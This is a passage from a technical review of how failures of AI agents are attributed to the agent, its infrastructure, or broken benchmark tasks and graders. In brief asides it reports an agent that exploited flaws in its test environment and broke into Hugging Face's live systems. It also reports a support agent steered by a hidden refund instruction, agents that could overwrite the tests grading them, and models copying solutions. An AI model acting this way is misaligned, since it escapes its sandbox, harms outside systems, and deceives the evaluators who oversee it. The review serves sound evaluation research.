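| Optimistic | $166.60 | −6.8% / 88.0% | 0% / 81.2% | 18.8% |

The finding that infrastructure accounts for 59.3 per cent of the ReAct loop's loss comes from one of two equally exact calculations. The other attributes none of the loss to infrastructure.

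*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes how banks handle the same problem when they explain why this year's forecast of loan losses differs from last year's. An analyst replaces the inputs one at a time and notes how the forecast changes at each step. The changes always add up to the total difference, but the amount attributed to each input depends on the order. Mei and Lin compare several remedies, including averaging over all orders, which gives the Shapley value. This takes up to 2ᵏ runs for k inputs, but an evaluator who varies only the policy and the environment needs just four.

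Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, analyse the case of two contributors, a mechanism and its inputs. Here the mechanism corresponds to the policy, and the inputs to what the environment shows it. They consider the dependence on order arbitrary, so they average the two orders. This gives 50 each in the invented example. For the ReAct loop, it gives about 30 per cent to infrastructure and 47 per cent to the policy.

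Averaging removes the arbitrary choice, but readers can easily take "50 each" to mean that repairing the fault would recover half the loss, when either repair would recover all of it. Reporting the four losses themselves is safer. Sharma does this in FinalityBench for two kinds of fault. For the rule-based policy, lost messages alone add $77.28 to the average loss and delays alone add $25.71, but the two together add only $89.81, which is $13.18 less than the sum. CausalLoss-Fin has no such table for policy and faults.

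A team can also have good reason to choose one order. If the payment processor guaranteed delivery and the developers relied on that guarantee, it makes sense to repair the messages first, since the policy would have worked under the promised conditions. But FinalityBench deliberately drops messages to test whether an agent can cope, so replacing the policy first comes closer to answering the evaluator's question. As with the overflowing hardware queue, someone has to check the specification to learn which side was supposed to handle the problem.

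### Planted causes

To test methods of attribution, Sharma built 545 episodes with known causes. For the infrastructure cases, a program took a task that the policy solved without faults, added one or two harmful faults and checked that a loss appeared. It also added harmless faults as distractors. Before it did so, a rule that simply named the earliest affected message scored 100 per cent, because there was nothing else to name. The episodes fall into four groups:

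- In 169 episodes, one fault causes the loss.
- In 126, two faults cause it together and neither would do so alone.
- In 70, either of two faults would be enough, so the loss is overdetermined.
- In 180, the faults have no effect and the policy loses money anyway.

The first four columns of figures give the percentage of episodes in which each method's first choice was a true cause. The last two come from a separate test of how much of $82,488.60 in infrastructure losses Sharma recovered by repairing what each method named.

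| Method | One fault | Both needed | Either enough | Agent error | Loss recovered | Replays per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blame the last irreversible action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Blame the first late or missing message | 7 | 13 | 53 | 0 | 12.5% | 1.0 |
| Vary agent steps only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 70.5 |
| Repair messages singly | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 82.4% | 8.4 |
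| Find a minimal sufficient set | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 2.3 |
| Shapley value | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 280.1 |

The method that varies only agent steps attributed all 365 infrastructure episodes, and their $114,383.40 cost, to the agent. Sharma points out that the zeros needed no experiment, since a model without variables for messages can't identify a message as the cause. Only the dollar total is an empirical result, and it depends on how common and costly faults are in this sandbox. The 0 per cent recovery is also partly due to the test's definition, which counts only messages as repairable. A developer who replaced the ReAct loop with the finality gate would have recovered the money in the $28.00 episode.

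This method is a simplified stand-in for published attribution tools, and Sharma warns against treating its scores as the scores those tools would give. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes one of them, which can replace what a tool returned to the agent, although it uses the agent's own steps to assign blame.

A method that leaves out the environment doesn't always blame the agent wrongly. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) varies a language-model agent's reasoning steps and tool calls, and attributes a failure to a step only if some replacement for it leads to success. The method repaired 42.7 per cent of failures overall but only 21.9 per cent on a set of hard web-search questions, where many failures came from gaps in the search results. When no replacement helps, such a method leaves the failure unexplained. In the payment sandbox, though, some replacement would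 nearly always succeed by luck, because the agent can ship the goods without knowing whether the money will come.

### One repair at a time

Repairing one message at a time identifies the cause when a single fault produces the loss or when two faults are both needed. When either of two faults is enough, every message scores zero, because repairing one fault leaves the other to cause the loss. The but-for test failed in the same way when it identified neither the wrong file nor the full disk as a cause.

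Such cases were uncommon in episodes where Sharma hadn't planted the cause. In 5.6 per cent of those with an infrastructure loss, repairing all the messages had an effect but no single repair did. Milder interactions were more common, and in 27.8 per cent of episodes the savings from single repairs didn't add up to the saving from repairing all the messages. The $28.00 episode is an example, because two repairs each save $28.00 and so appear to save $56.00 in total.

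A minimal sufficient set contains the fewest messages that leave no loss when repaired together. To find one, a program tries single messages, then pairs, then groups of three, and stops at the first set that works, so it needs only 2.3 replays on average. In the 320 episodes Sharma searched, no set had more than two messages, so the limit of three never mattered. If we treat each fault as a variable, the result is an actual cause under Halpern's modified definition with no variables frozen.

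Because the search stops early, in the $28.00 episode it would return only the missing message or the reordering, whichever it tried first. One cause is enough for an engineer who just wants to eliminate the loss, but an evaluator who has to explain the loss, or divide it among the teams responsible for each system, needs the other causes too. Shapley values identify them, but computing these values takes 280.1 replays per episode. If each replay took a minute, as it might with a slower agent, finding the set would take just over two minutes, and computing the Shapley values would take more than four and a half hours.

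### Agent errors combined with faults

The planted episodes assume the same order of changes as the three-term formula. Each infrastructure case starts with a policy that succeeds and then adds a fault, so the fault counts as the true cause. Someone could equally start with the finality gate succeeding despite the fault and then swap in the ReAct loop, and the policy would count as the true cause. The perfect scores for assigning losses to the right side therefore don't show which order is right. Sharma acknowledges that this assignment is exact by construction and that identifying the message is the harder problem.

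The earlier timer case, unlike any of the planted episodes, combines an agent error with a fault that would have caused the loss by itself. A faulty timer killed the session just before the agent's command could delete the customer table. If we count a failed run as a loss of 100, the four results are as follows.

| | Timer faulty | Timer repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original agent | 100 | 100 |
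| Better agent | 100 | 0 |

Repairing the timer first doesn't reduce the loss, so Sharma's formula assigns all 100 to the agent, even though the timer caused the failure and the command never ran. Replacing the agent first assigns all 100 to the timer. Averaging over the two orders assigns 50 to each. The four losses are the same whichever fault took effect first, so none of these results can identify the cause. The modified definition holds one fault's effect fixed, but none of Sharma's methods does.

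### Beyond deterministic policies

All these results come from one sandbox and from policies that always do the same thing in the same situation. Sharma tested no language model in CausalLoss-Fin. With a language model, the evaluator would have to repeat each replay and estimate the loss as an average with a margin of error, instead of calculating it exactly.

The share of infrastructure losses could also be much smaller. FinalityBench briefly tested three Gemini models on 86 episodes, and the models used the probe in 99.6 per cent of them without being told to prefer it. Gemini 3.6 Flash made exactly the right decision in 93.0 per cent of episodes, the same rate as the finality gate, though its average loss was $13.99 compared with the gate's $6.30. An agent that relies on the probe is at little risk from missing messages, so the ReAct loop's 59.3 per cent is a poor predictor of what such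 models would lose.

The interventions themselves can also be used on language-model agents. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records the replies an agent gets from its tools, then reruns the agent with one reply changed. Calls that match the recording get the recorded reply. Once the agent departs from its original course, later calls go to the real tools. AgentCheck injects one fault at a time, so it can't create a case where either of two faults would be enough to cause the failure.

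Finding the fault afterwards is harder than creating it. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, corrupt what a language-model agent retrieves at a known step of a search, let the agent continue, and test whether various methods can locate that step. When they corrupted the second step, the best of four methods located it in 59 per cent of 51 failed runs.

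## Language-model agents: reading the transcript or replaying the run

Sharma could measure the effect of a lost message with a single replay because the policies and the sandbox were deterministic. Most language-model agents behave differently from one run to the next, and many work in environments that nobody can restore exactly. An evaluator can look for the cause of an agent's failure in two ways. A person or another model can read the transcript, the written record of the trajectory, and identify the step that decided the result. Or the evaluator can return the run to an earlier step, change something and let the agent continue.

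Reading a transcript costs little, and it is possible when replaying the run isn't. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the language model DeepSeek-v4-pro read condensed records of 275 runs for a total of $1.91. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent driven by OpenAI models that exploited flaws in its test environment and then got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody could reasonably rerun that intrusion with one step changed. Investigators reconstructed it from more than 70,000 messages and files, and on each pass through the record they found evidence they had missed before.

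### Accuracy on Who&When and its successors

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Experts labelled the decisive step in each run, the earliest step whose correction alone would have made the run succeed. This applies the but-for test to single steps, but the experts judged from the transcript what would have happened. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the first models tested on the benchmark named the labelled step in 25.5 per cent of runs in one half and 8.8 per cent in the other.

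Attribution is difficult partly because Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it had been shown. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures that includes the agents' inputs. A model that could search the record found the labelled step in 17 per cent of cases from the outputs alone and in 30 per cent from the full record. When it could also rerun the system to check its guesses, it found the step in 33 per cent, only six more failures. But the reruns continued for only three steps after the change, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, so the reruns often couldn't show whether the task would have succeeded.

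In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) avoid expert labels by creating the failures themselves. They replay the first part of a successful run, inject an error at one step and let the run continue. They keep only the runs that then fail (*ReCast*, 2026), so the injected error is a but-for cause by construction. The benchmark contains 12,326 such failures. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested three general-purpose models on 311 of them, all from one agent system. The models found the injected error in 56 to 59 per cent of runs.

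The injected errors are easier to spot than they should be, which casts doubt on what looks like a large improvement on Who&When. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and had it score each step without seeing the task or any other step. It found the error in all 311 runs, and in 95 per cent of 3,276 runs from another agent system. A reader could therefore get a perfect score without checking one step against another.

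Models trained on the labels learned a different shortcut. In the 311 runs, the agent's recorded reasoning nearly always stopped at the injected error, and the trained models scored almost 100 per cent by relying on this. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the two general-purpose models given the same text lost at most 9 points. Projects such as *AgenTracer*, which uses replays and injected faults to label failures and then trains a small model to read transcripts, could have the same problem. Its model beat much larger ones on Who&When, but such a score is convincing only if someone has checked for shortcuts like these.

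Naagarajan and Streif found that an even simpler shortcut, always naming the last step, was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time in the benchmarks they examined. Many of these failures are omissions, where the agent gives up while it could still reach the goal, and the label marks the point where it gave up. Naagarajan and Streif also replayed their own set of customer-service runs to look for a database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those 66, naming the last step did hardly better than chance.

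### Several defensible causes

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that each failure has one decisive step. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently read 289 runs and marked every step they thought had caused a failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one. Some disagreements came from different ideas of how the agents should have worked. One expert might expect them to search the web first, while another might accept starting with code.

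The formal theory predicts some of this disagreement. A run can have several but-for causes, each with a degree of responsibility of 1, and a benchmark that accepts only one of them will mark the other correct answers wrong. In and colleagues instead rank the steps by how many experts marked them and compare that ranking with one produced by running a model several times. On the longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. They conclude that models had seemed bad at attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only a single answer.

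That explains some of the low scores, but a ranking by votes still measures agreement. Three experts can agree on a step whose correction would have changed nothing, and an expert who marks a step alone may be mistaken rather than offering another valid perspective. Replaying the run can test each proposed step. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had 13 models read 62 failed runs in a simulated back office for an online shop. Each model named one step and a replacement action. A program then restored the run to that step, carried out the replacement and let the original agent continue. It did this five times. For comparison, it also restored the run five times and repeated the agent's original action.

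In one run, an agent paid a customer compensation for late deliveries, but its email to the customer was missing or incomplete according to the checker. The 13 models proposed these repairs:

| Proposed change | Models | Passes with the change | Passes with the original action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 43: send a different email | 9 | 5 of 5 for seven models, 4 of 5 for two | 1 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up an order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
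| Step 34: look up a different order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: pay a larger refund | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The new email clearly helped. Looking up the right order nine steps earlier may have helped too, but the evidence is weaker, because a gap of 3 passes to 0 would arise by chance about one time in six. The objection from In and colleagues therefore seems to hold here even when steps are judged by repairing them rather than by opinion. The larger refund made things worse. A reader who proposed it would have been only one step away from the most popular answer, but the change turned a run with a fair chance of recovery into one that failed in every replay.

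Across all 62 runs, the best model's repairs raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, although none of the differences between models was statistically significant. Models that agreed most with the others about the decisive step were not reliably the best at repairing runs (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.43).

These results don't show whether a reader can tell agent failures from test environment failures. Canale and Soulis excluded runs that ended because of infrastructure errors, and the injected errors in *Who&When Pro* are all agent mistakes. In both benchmarks, a reader that always blamed the agent would always choose correctly between the two.

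### Telling an external fault from normal behaviour

Zhang and colleagues built AgentChaosBench to test whether models can recognise faults outside the agent. They took five applications, including one that answers questions by querying a database and one that writes books, and gave each five inputs. They ran every input once normally and once with each of ten faults, for a total of 275 runs. They then removed all signs of the injected faults from the records. A reader saw one line per event, with its duration, output size and a short preview, and ranked the possible faults along with a "no fault" option.

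The five models ranked the correct fault first in only 14 to 25 per cent of the faulty runs, compared with 9 per cent for guessing. The table shows how often two of the models ranked it in their top three. The last row shows how many normal runs those two correctly labelled as normal.

| Condition (25 runs each) | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tool returns an error | 25 | 24 |
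| A request to another agent times out | 20 | 23 |
| Another agent's reply is delayed | 13 | 7 |
| A tool's reply is delayed | 9 | 11 |
| The same tool call repeats | 6 | 2 |
| A call goes to the wrong tool | 5 | 3 |
| A task goes to the wrong agent | 3 | 10 |
| An oversized reply fills the model's context | 1 | 0 |
| A tool's output is altered | 5 | 4 |
| A safety check passes a forbidden request | 1 | 1 |
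| No fault | 24 | 22 |

Both models were good at recognising normal runs, but they also usually mistook a bypassed safety check for normal behaviour. They found faults that leave an error message and missed most of the others. When such a model finds no external fault, the evaluator can therefore conclude little more than that no tool reported an error. Altered outputs are especially dangerous for attribution, because the agent then appears to have made a mistake with good information.

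Zhang and colleagues also gave three Qwen models the fault-free run of the same input for comparison. The share of runs with the right fault in the top three rose by 4 to 11 points. For Qwen3-14B, recognition of oversized replies rose by 55 points and of delayed tools by 35, since both stand out next to a normal run. Recognition of altered outputs fell by 5 to 15 points, and the comparison didn't help with bypassed safety checks. A bypassed check reports "pass", as a working check does in the normal run, so the reader needs to know the safety policy to see that the bypassed check's result is wrong.

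Stronger models might do better than these five, which had no special preparation. The benchmark also leaves out the hardest part of an evaluator's decision, because it doesn't offer "the agent made a mistake" as an answer. *Verifying the Verifiers* addresses that choice for coding tasks, where a judge has to say whether the agent failed or the task was defective. The best judge, GPT-5.2 Codex with a sandbox for running code and tests, scored 0.833 for agreement with human labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human annotators scored 0.929 for agreement with one another. Weaker models too often blamed the task for the agent's failures.

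Long records add another difficulty because a judge may settle on a plausible answer before reading the relevant part. Raj and colleagues collected 50 failed runs with a median record length of 286,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads). The records include the agent's actions, sandbox files and grader outputs, and the labels include faults in the environment or grader. Repeatedly prompting Claude Opus 4.8 to look for evidence it hadn't yet examined raised its score from 0.471 to 0.608 out of 1, while prompting it only to reconsider raised the score to 0.479. GPT-5.5, however, improved equally with either kind of prompt, from 0.356 to 0.569.

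### Resampling a step

Shah's Causal Agent Replay can replace a tool's reply, but it mainly resamples the agent's own steps. It restores the agent's history at a given step, draws a new action from the same model and continues the run to the end. It does this many times for each step and records how often the outcome is bad.

In Shah's example, a support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The run has four steps: an order lookup, the decision to refund, the refund and a confirmation message. Suppose the agent would decide to refund in 40 per cent of redraws, a figure invented here for illustration.

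| Step redrawn | Runs with a wrongful refund |
| --- | --- |
| Look up the order | 40% |
| Decide to refund | 40% |
| Issue the refund | 100% |
| Write the confirmation | 100% |

Redrawing the lookup seems to help as much as redrawing the decision, but only because the agent then makes the decision again. Shah therefore picks the last step where a redraw still has a statistically clear effect and calls it the point of commitment. In this example, that step is the decision, although the refund happened one step later.

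If two steps cause a failure only in combination, their separate effects can add up to more than the total, so the tool can also compute Shapley values. In a synthetic test where two steps both had to go wrong for the run to fail, it computed values of 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact value of 0.455 each. Shah validated the methods only on synthetic models like this one, so their accuracy on real agent failures is still unknown.

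Resampling partly solves the problem of Bob and the 100-digit code. It draws only actions the agent is reasonably likely to take, so a lucky guess that would have saved the run has almost no effect on the result. But it also can't reveal a fault in a consistent policy. If the agent issues the refund every time, redrawing any step changes nothing, and the method identifies no point of commitment. The same happens if a broken tool returns false data at the start and every redraw relies on it.

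An evaluator can tell these cases apart with two other interventions the tool offers. One replaces the false reply with the correct one, and the other switches to a different model from that step on. If the original agent succeeds with the correct reply, the false reply contributed to the failure. If a different model succeeds despite the false reply, the original agent missed a chance to recover. Both can be true of the same run, as in the $28.00 payment loss.

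### From the but-for test to a difference in probabilities

When the agent's policy is stochastic, the but-for test becomes a difference between two probabilities, P(failure | unchanged) − P(failure | changed). Both are measured by running forward from the same step.

The unchanged replays matter because the original failure may have been bad luck. When Canale and Soulis restored runs at random steps and repeated the agent's own action, the agent went on to succeed 27.7 per cent of the time. An evaluator who made an irrelevant change at those steps and compared the results only with the recorded failures would have credited the change with turning more than a quarter of the failures into successes.

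Even a real difference in failure rates doesn't settle what would have happened in one particular run. Suppose the agent fails 80 per cent of runs with the simulator unchanged and 50 per cent with a tool repaired. In 100 pairs of runs, where both runs in a pair use the same random draws, the unchanged run fails in 80 pairs and the repaired run passes in 50. Those two groups must overlap in at least 30 pairs and can overlap in at most 50, so the repair would have prevented between 30 and 50 of the 80 failures, or 37.5 to 62.5 per cent. The failure rates alone can't narrow that range. To find out whether the repair would have prevented a given failure, the evaluator would have to reproduce that run's random draws.

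Measuring a difference also takes many runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp use a standard planning formula, which can be rearranged to give the number of runs n needed with and without the change:

n ≈ 2p(1 − p) × (2.8/d)²

Here p is the typical failure rate and d is the true difference. With this many runs, an evaluator has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The table uses p = 0.5, which requires the most runs, and assumes one minute per replay.

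| Difference in failure rate | Runs on each side | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 points | 16 | about half an hour |
| 30 points | 44 | about 1.5 hours |
| 20 points | 98 | about 3.3 hours |
| 10 points | 392 | about 13 hours |
| 5 points | 1,568 | about 52 hours |

Halving the difference you want to detect quadruples the number of runs needed. Adaptive sampling, which stops early when the answer is clear, can reduce that number. The formula is only approximate for small numbers of runs, but it shows why five replays per change can establish little about a single run unless the effect is very large.

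The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Repeated runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence for a claim about many tasks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that in one design, 864 runs on each side would be equivalent to only 400 to 550 independent runs.

### Copies that agree and are still wrong

All these comparisons assume that the evaluator has returned the run to its earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption in a simulated environment where tool calls failed at random, with a probability of 0.05 in one condition and 0.20 in another. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model could add variation. They saved snapshots at 24 points and computed a hash of each, a short code that changes if any of the saved data changes. The restored snapshots had the same hashes as the originals, but 9 of the 24 restored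 runs diverged from the original runs at the lower failure rate, and 20 did at the higher rate.

The snapshots had left out the simulator's position in its sequence of random numbers. The simulator used this sequence, which is fixed by a starting number called the seed, to decide which tool calls would fail. If the original run had used seven numbers by the time of the snapshot, the eighth would decide its next call. A restored copy started again from the same seed, so the first number would decide its next call instead. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, all 24 runs matched the original at both failure rates.

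Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed the problem. Five copies of each snapshot agreed in all 24 cases because they all restarted the sequence at the same wrong place. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored copies without setting a seed, the copies disagreed in 17 of 24 cases at the lower rate and 22 at the higher. Setting the same seed for every copy removed this warning sign but did not make the copies match the original. Agreement among copies shows that the restoration is repeatable, but they can all be missing the same information.

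Comparing final results wouldn't have helped either, because the program retried each failed call until it worked, so the final grade never changed. A language-model agent might give up after a failed call or try something else, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure how often such differences affect real agents.

A replay that doesn't reproduce the original run's randomness can lead an evaluator to blame the agent for a simulator failure. Suppose a payment tool fails at random, the agent gives up and the run fails. The evaluator restores an earlier step and rewords one of the agent's messages. In the replay, the random stream is at a different position, so the tool works and the run passes. The evaluator then blames the original message for a failure that the tool caused. An unchanged replay from the same snapshot would also pass, which would show that the message wasn't to blame. But the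 evaluator still wouldn't learn what went wrong in the original run, because the tool failure never recurs in the restored copy.

### Replay certificates

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who uses replay to attribute an agent's failure should report a replay certificate, which is the measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run under a fixed policy chosen for the test. The reference has to be the original run's own continuation or a run rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions from the start, not another copy of the snapshot. The evaluator also has to decide in advance how much agreement is enough.

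Finding out what would have happened in one particular run requires a restored run that matches the reference run exactly when nothing is changed. Estimating a change in the failure rate only requires that restored runs fail as often as uninterrupted ones, within a stated margin. Confirming a margin of 5 percentage points would take around 1,500 independent pairs of runs.

Exact agreement may be impossible for models that another company hosts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model. They could compare four pairs of replies, and none matched. A model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 calls. Four pairs is a small sample, but it shows why evaluators can't assume that setting a seed makes a hosted agent repeatable.

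Several earlier methods replay real runs, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reports a certificate. DoVer edits an agent's plan or message at a saved step and resumes from there. REFLECT adds a corrective message to a recorded conversation and reruns the agent. Causal Agent Replay is meant to report how often replayed actions match the recorded ones, but Shah gives no figure. ReplayRCA comes closer because it reproduces every recorded observation exactly before changing anything. Its simulated shop is also deterministic, so a replay has no environment random stream to restore.

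A certificate covers only what the test policy exercised, so a certified snapshot can still omit something that matters only to a different agent. Restoring a snapshot can also fail without an error message. In AppWorld, a simulated set of phone-style apps, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, but the program kept using a version in memory. They noticed only because they checked the restored data against the snapshot.

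Finally, the agent's history has to match the state of the sandbox. Suppose an agent deleted a customer table at step 5, and the evaluator restores the run at step 10 with the deletion edited out of the transcript. The transcript now implies that the table exists, but the table is still gone. This replay tests how the agent responds to a misleading history. To find out how the deletion affected the run, the evaluator has to go back to a point before step 5.

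## Broken tasks and graders in agent benchmarks

An evaluator can replay a run perfectly and still attribute a failure to the wrong side if the task was impossible or the grader was wrong. Such defects cause false failures, where the agent did the work or could not have done it, and false passes, where the agent gets credit for work it didn't do. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of error when they applied their Agentic Benchmark Checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks and seven had flawed grading.

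OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer. Of its 46 Chrome browser tasks, 13 no longer worked because the live websites they used had changed. The grader looked for particular page elements, some of which had moved or disappeared. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the score of the best open-source agent at the time by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28 per cent of 46, the estimate is right only if the agent would have passed all 13 tasks on working websites.

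τ-bench has agents handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. Some requests break the rules, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. The grader checks that the database hasn't changed, so an agent that does nothing also passes. These tasks make up 38 per cent of the airline set and 6 per cent of the retail set. An agent that returned only empty replies scored 38 per cent on the airline tasks, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o at 35 per cent. Like the vacuous passes in hardware verification, a pass here is no evidence that the agent knows the rules.

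Zhu and colleagues found other false passes:

| Benchmark | Defect | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Lancer | agents can overwrite the tests that grade them | an agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | scores 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | the grader looks for an attack command in a log, not for whether it ran | scores 32.5 points too high |
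| CVE-Bench | agents can contact a banned server directly, without attacking the website | scores 10 points too high |

Both defects in CVE-Bench were repaired, but no repairs are reported for OSWorld, τ-bench or the other two. Anyone relying on a score from those benchmarks has to check which version produced it and what the maintainers had changed by then.

### Coding benchmarks audited in 2026

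SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on real bug reports. The agent gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and the grader runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4 per cent of the tasks (82) turned out to have serious flaws:

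- In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report. A fix that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide. One developer's fix had solved three separate problems, and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.
- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other flaws.

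OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the overall rate would be 16.4 per cent.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter that the task description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A model that works out its own fix can therefore fail a narrow test that a model remembering the official fix would pass. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark instead of repairing it, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

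OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI investigators, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that a separate audit of the whole set found 15 to 24 per cent of tasks unsolvable. Its author told the maintainers and got no reply.

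Models can still pass many of the broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3 per cent of the benchmark, so even by the lower count, the broken tasks it passed must make up at least 7.7 per cent of the benchmark. Some tests are too weak to catch an incomplete fix, and models can also find the answer without solving the problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

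Terminal-Bench's maintainers repaired defective tasks in version 2.0. Of the 28 that Buchanan and colleagues found, 57 per cent had a grader that didn't match the instructions, 43 per cent had stopped working properly because outside software or websites had changed, and 29 per cent had problems with the environment, such as too little memory. Some had more than one defect. In one task, the grader required the agent to leave a database file byte-for-byte identical, but this requirement was missing from the instructions until the maintainers added it.

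Five tasks accounted for 62.7 per cent of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Agents passed each of the five at most 15 per cent of the time before the repairs and more than half the time afterwards. These repairs were mostly to the grader. Other repairs made tasks stricter and lowered their pass rates. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that every task in the repaired version, 2.1, has been solved.

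### The reference-solution test

An evaluator can check a task by running a reference solution through the same environment and grader. If the solution fails, something is wrong with the environment, the grader or the solution itself, and the evaluator can't conclude anything about an agent that also failed. If it passes, the task is solvable, and the agent's actions are a but-for cause of the failure because replacing them with the reference solution produces a pass. The grader may also be a but-for cause if it rejected a correct solution that differs from the reference.

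The `get_annotation` task shows this limit. The developers' fix passes because it defines a function with that name. SWE-bench takes its tests from the official fixes, so running those fixes can't reveal tests that are too narrow. To find such tests, an evaluator has to run a second correct solution, written by someone who hasn't seen the official fix, or read what the failed agents submitted.

The test is better at finding tasks that have stopped working. Every such defect in Terminal-Bench 2.0 broke the reference solution, whereas cheaper models that read the tasks often disagreed about which ones had stopped working. Buchanan and colleagues also examined 34 tasks from the Harbor-Index collection and found several whose graders rejected the reference solution. Another task had an incorrect reference answer, which their automated audit missed.

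The evaluator has to run the test on the machines the agents will use. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI uses only the 484 of 500 tasks that it validated on its own infrastructure. The evaluator also has to repeat the test, because a website or software package can change after the solution passes.

Running an agent that does nothing is a useful second check, since it would have exposed the τ-bench problem.

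| Reference solution | Doing nothing | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fails | fails | a failure says nothing about the agent |
| fails | passes | neither a pass nor a failure says anything about the agent |
| passes | passes | the task is solvable, but a pass may require no work |
| passes | fails | the task is solvable and requires some action, but the grader may still reject correct work or accept a shortcut |

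### ProbeAgent

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds both checks into a program that generates new agent tests, called probes. Each probe has an environment, an instruction, a checker and a reference solution. The program accepts a probe only if the checker passes the reference solution and fails a run in which the agent does nothing. A language model then searches the instruction and checker for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions.

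Over 1,451 rounds of building probes, the two runs led to 349 rejections. The reviewing model rejected another 638, which is 58 per cent of those that survived the runs. Its most common finding was a shortcut that earned a pass without the intended work, which it reported in 565 rounds. In 255 rounds, the checker enforced a requirement that wasn't in the instruction. The reviewer was the same model that built the probes, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a separate session, so it may have missed mistakes it tends to make when building them.

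Huang and colleagues then tested 22 agent configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, in 347 environments. They collected 1,244 failures, counting every diagnosed error in a failed run separately. The reference solution passed in all nine audited environments where every tested agent had failed. They classified 940 of the failures and attributed 95.0 per cent to real problems with the task, 3.1 per cent to the harness and 1.9 per cent to output format.

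In a manual check of 20 randomly chosen environments, six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. Some checkers required a particular spacing or order of items that the instruction didn't specify. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent, but the check does show that a probe can pass every automated check and still be defective. These defects don't contradict the 95.0 per cent, because an agent can make a real mistake in an environment that also has an ambiguous format.

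To find out whether an error is typical of the agent, ProbeAgent builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change the setting. If an agent stops before saving a report based on a spreadsheet, a sibling might ask it to save the results of a database query. Huang and colleagues attribute the error to the agent's behaviour if it recurs in at least two-thirds of three or more siblings. They tested 119 explanations this way:

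| Result in the sibling tasks | Explanations |
| --- | --- |
| recurred often enough to count as agent behaviour | 20 |
| recurred less often | 26 |
| never recurred | 48 |
| fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

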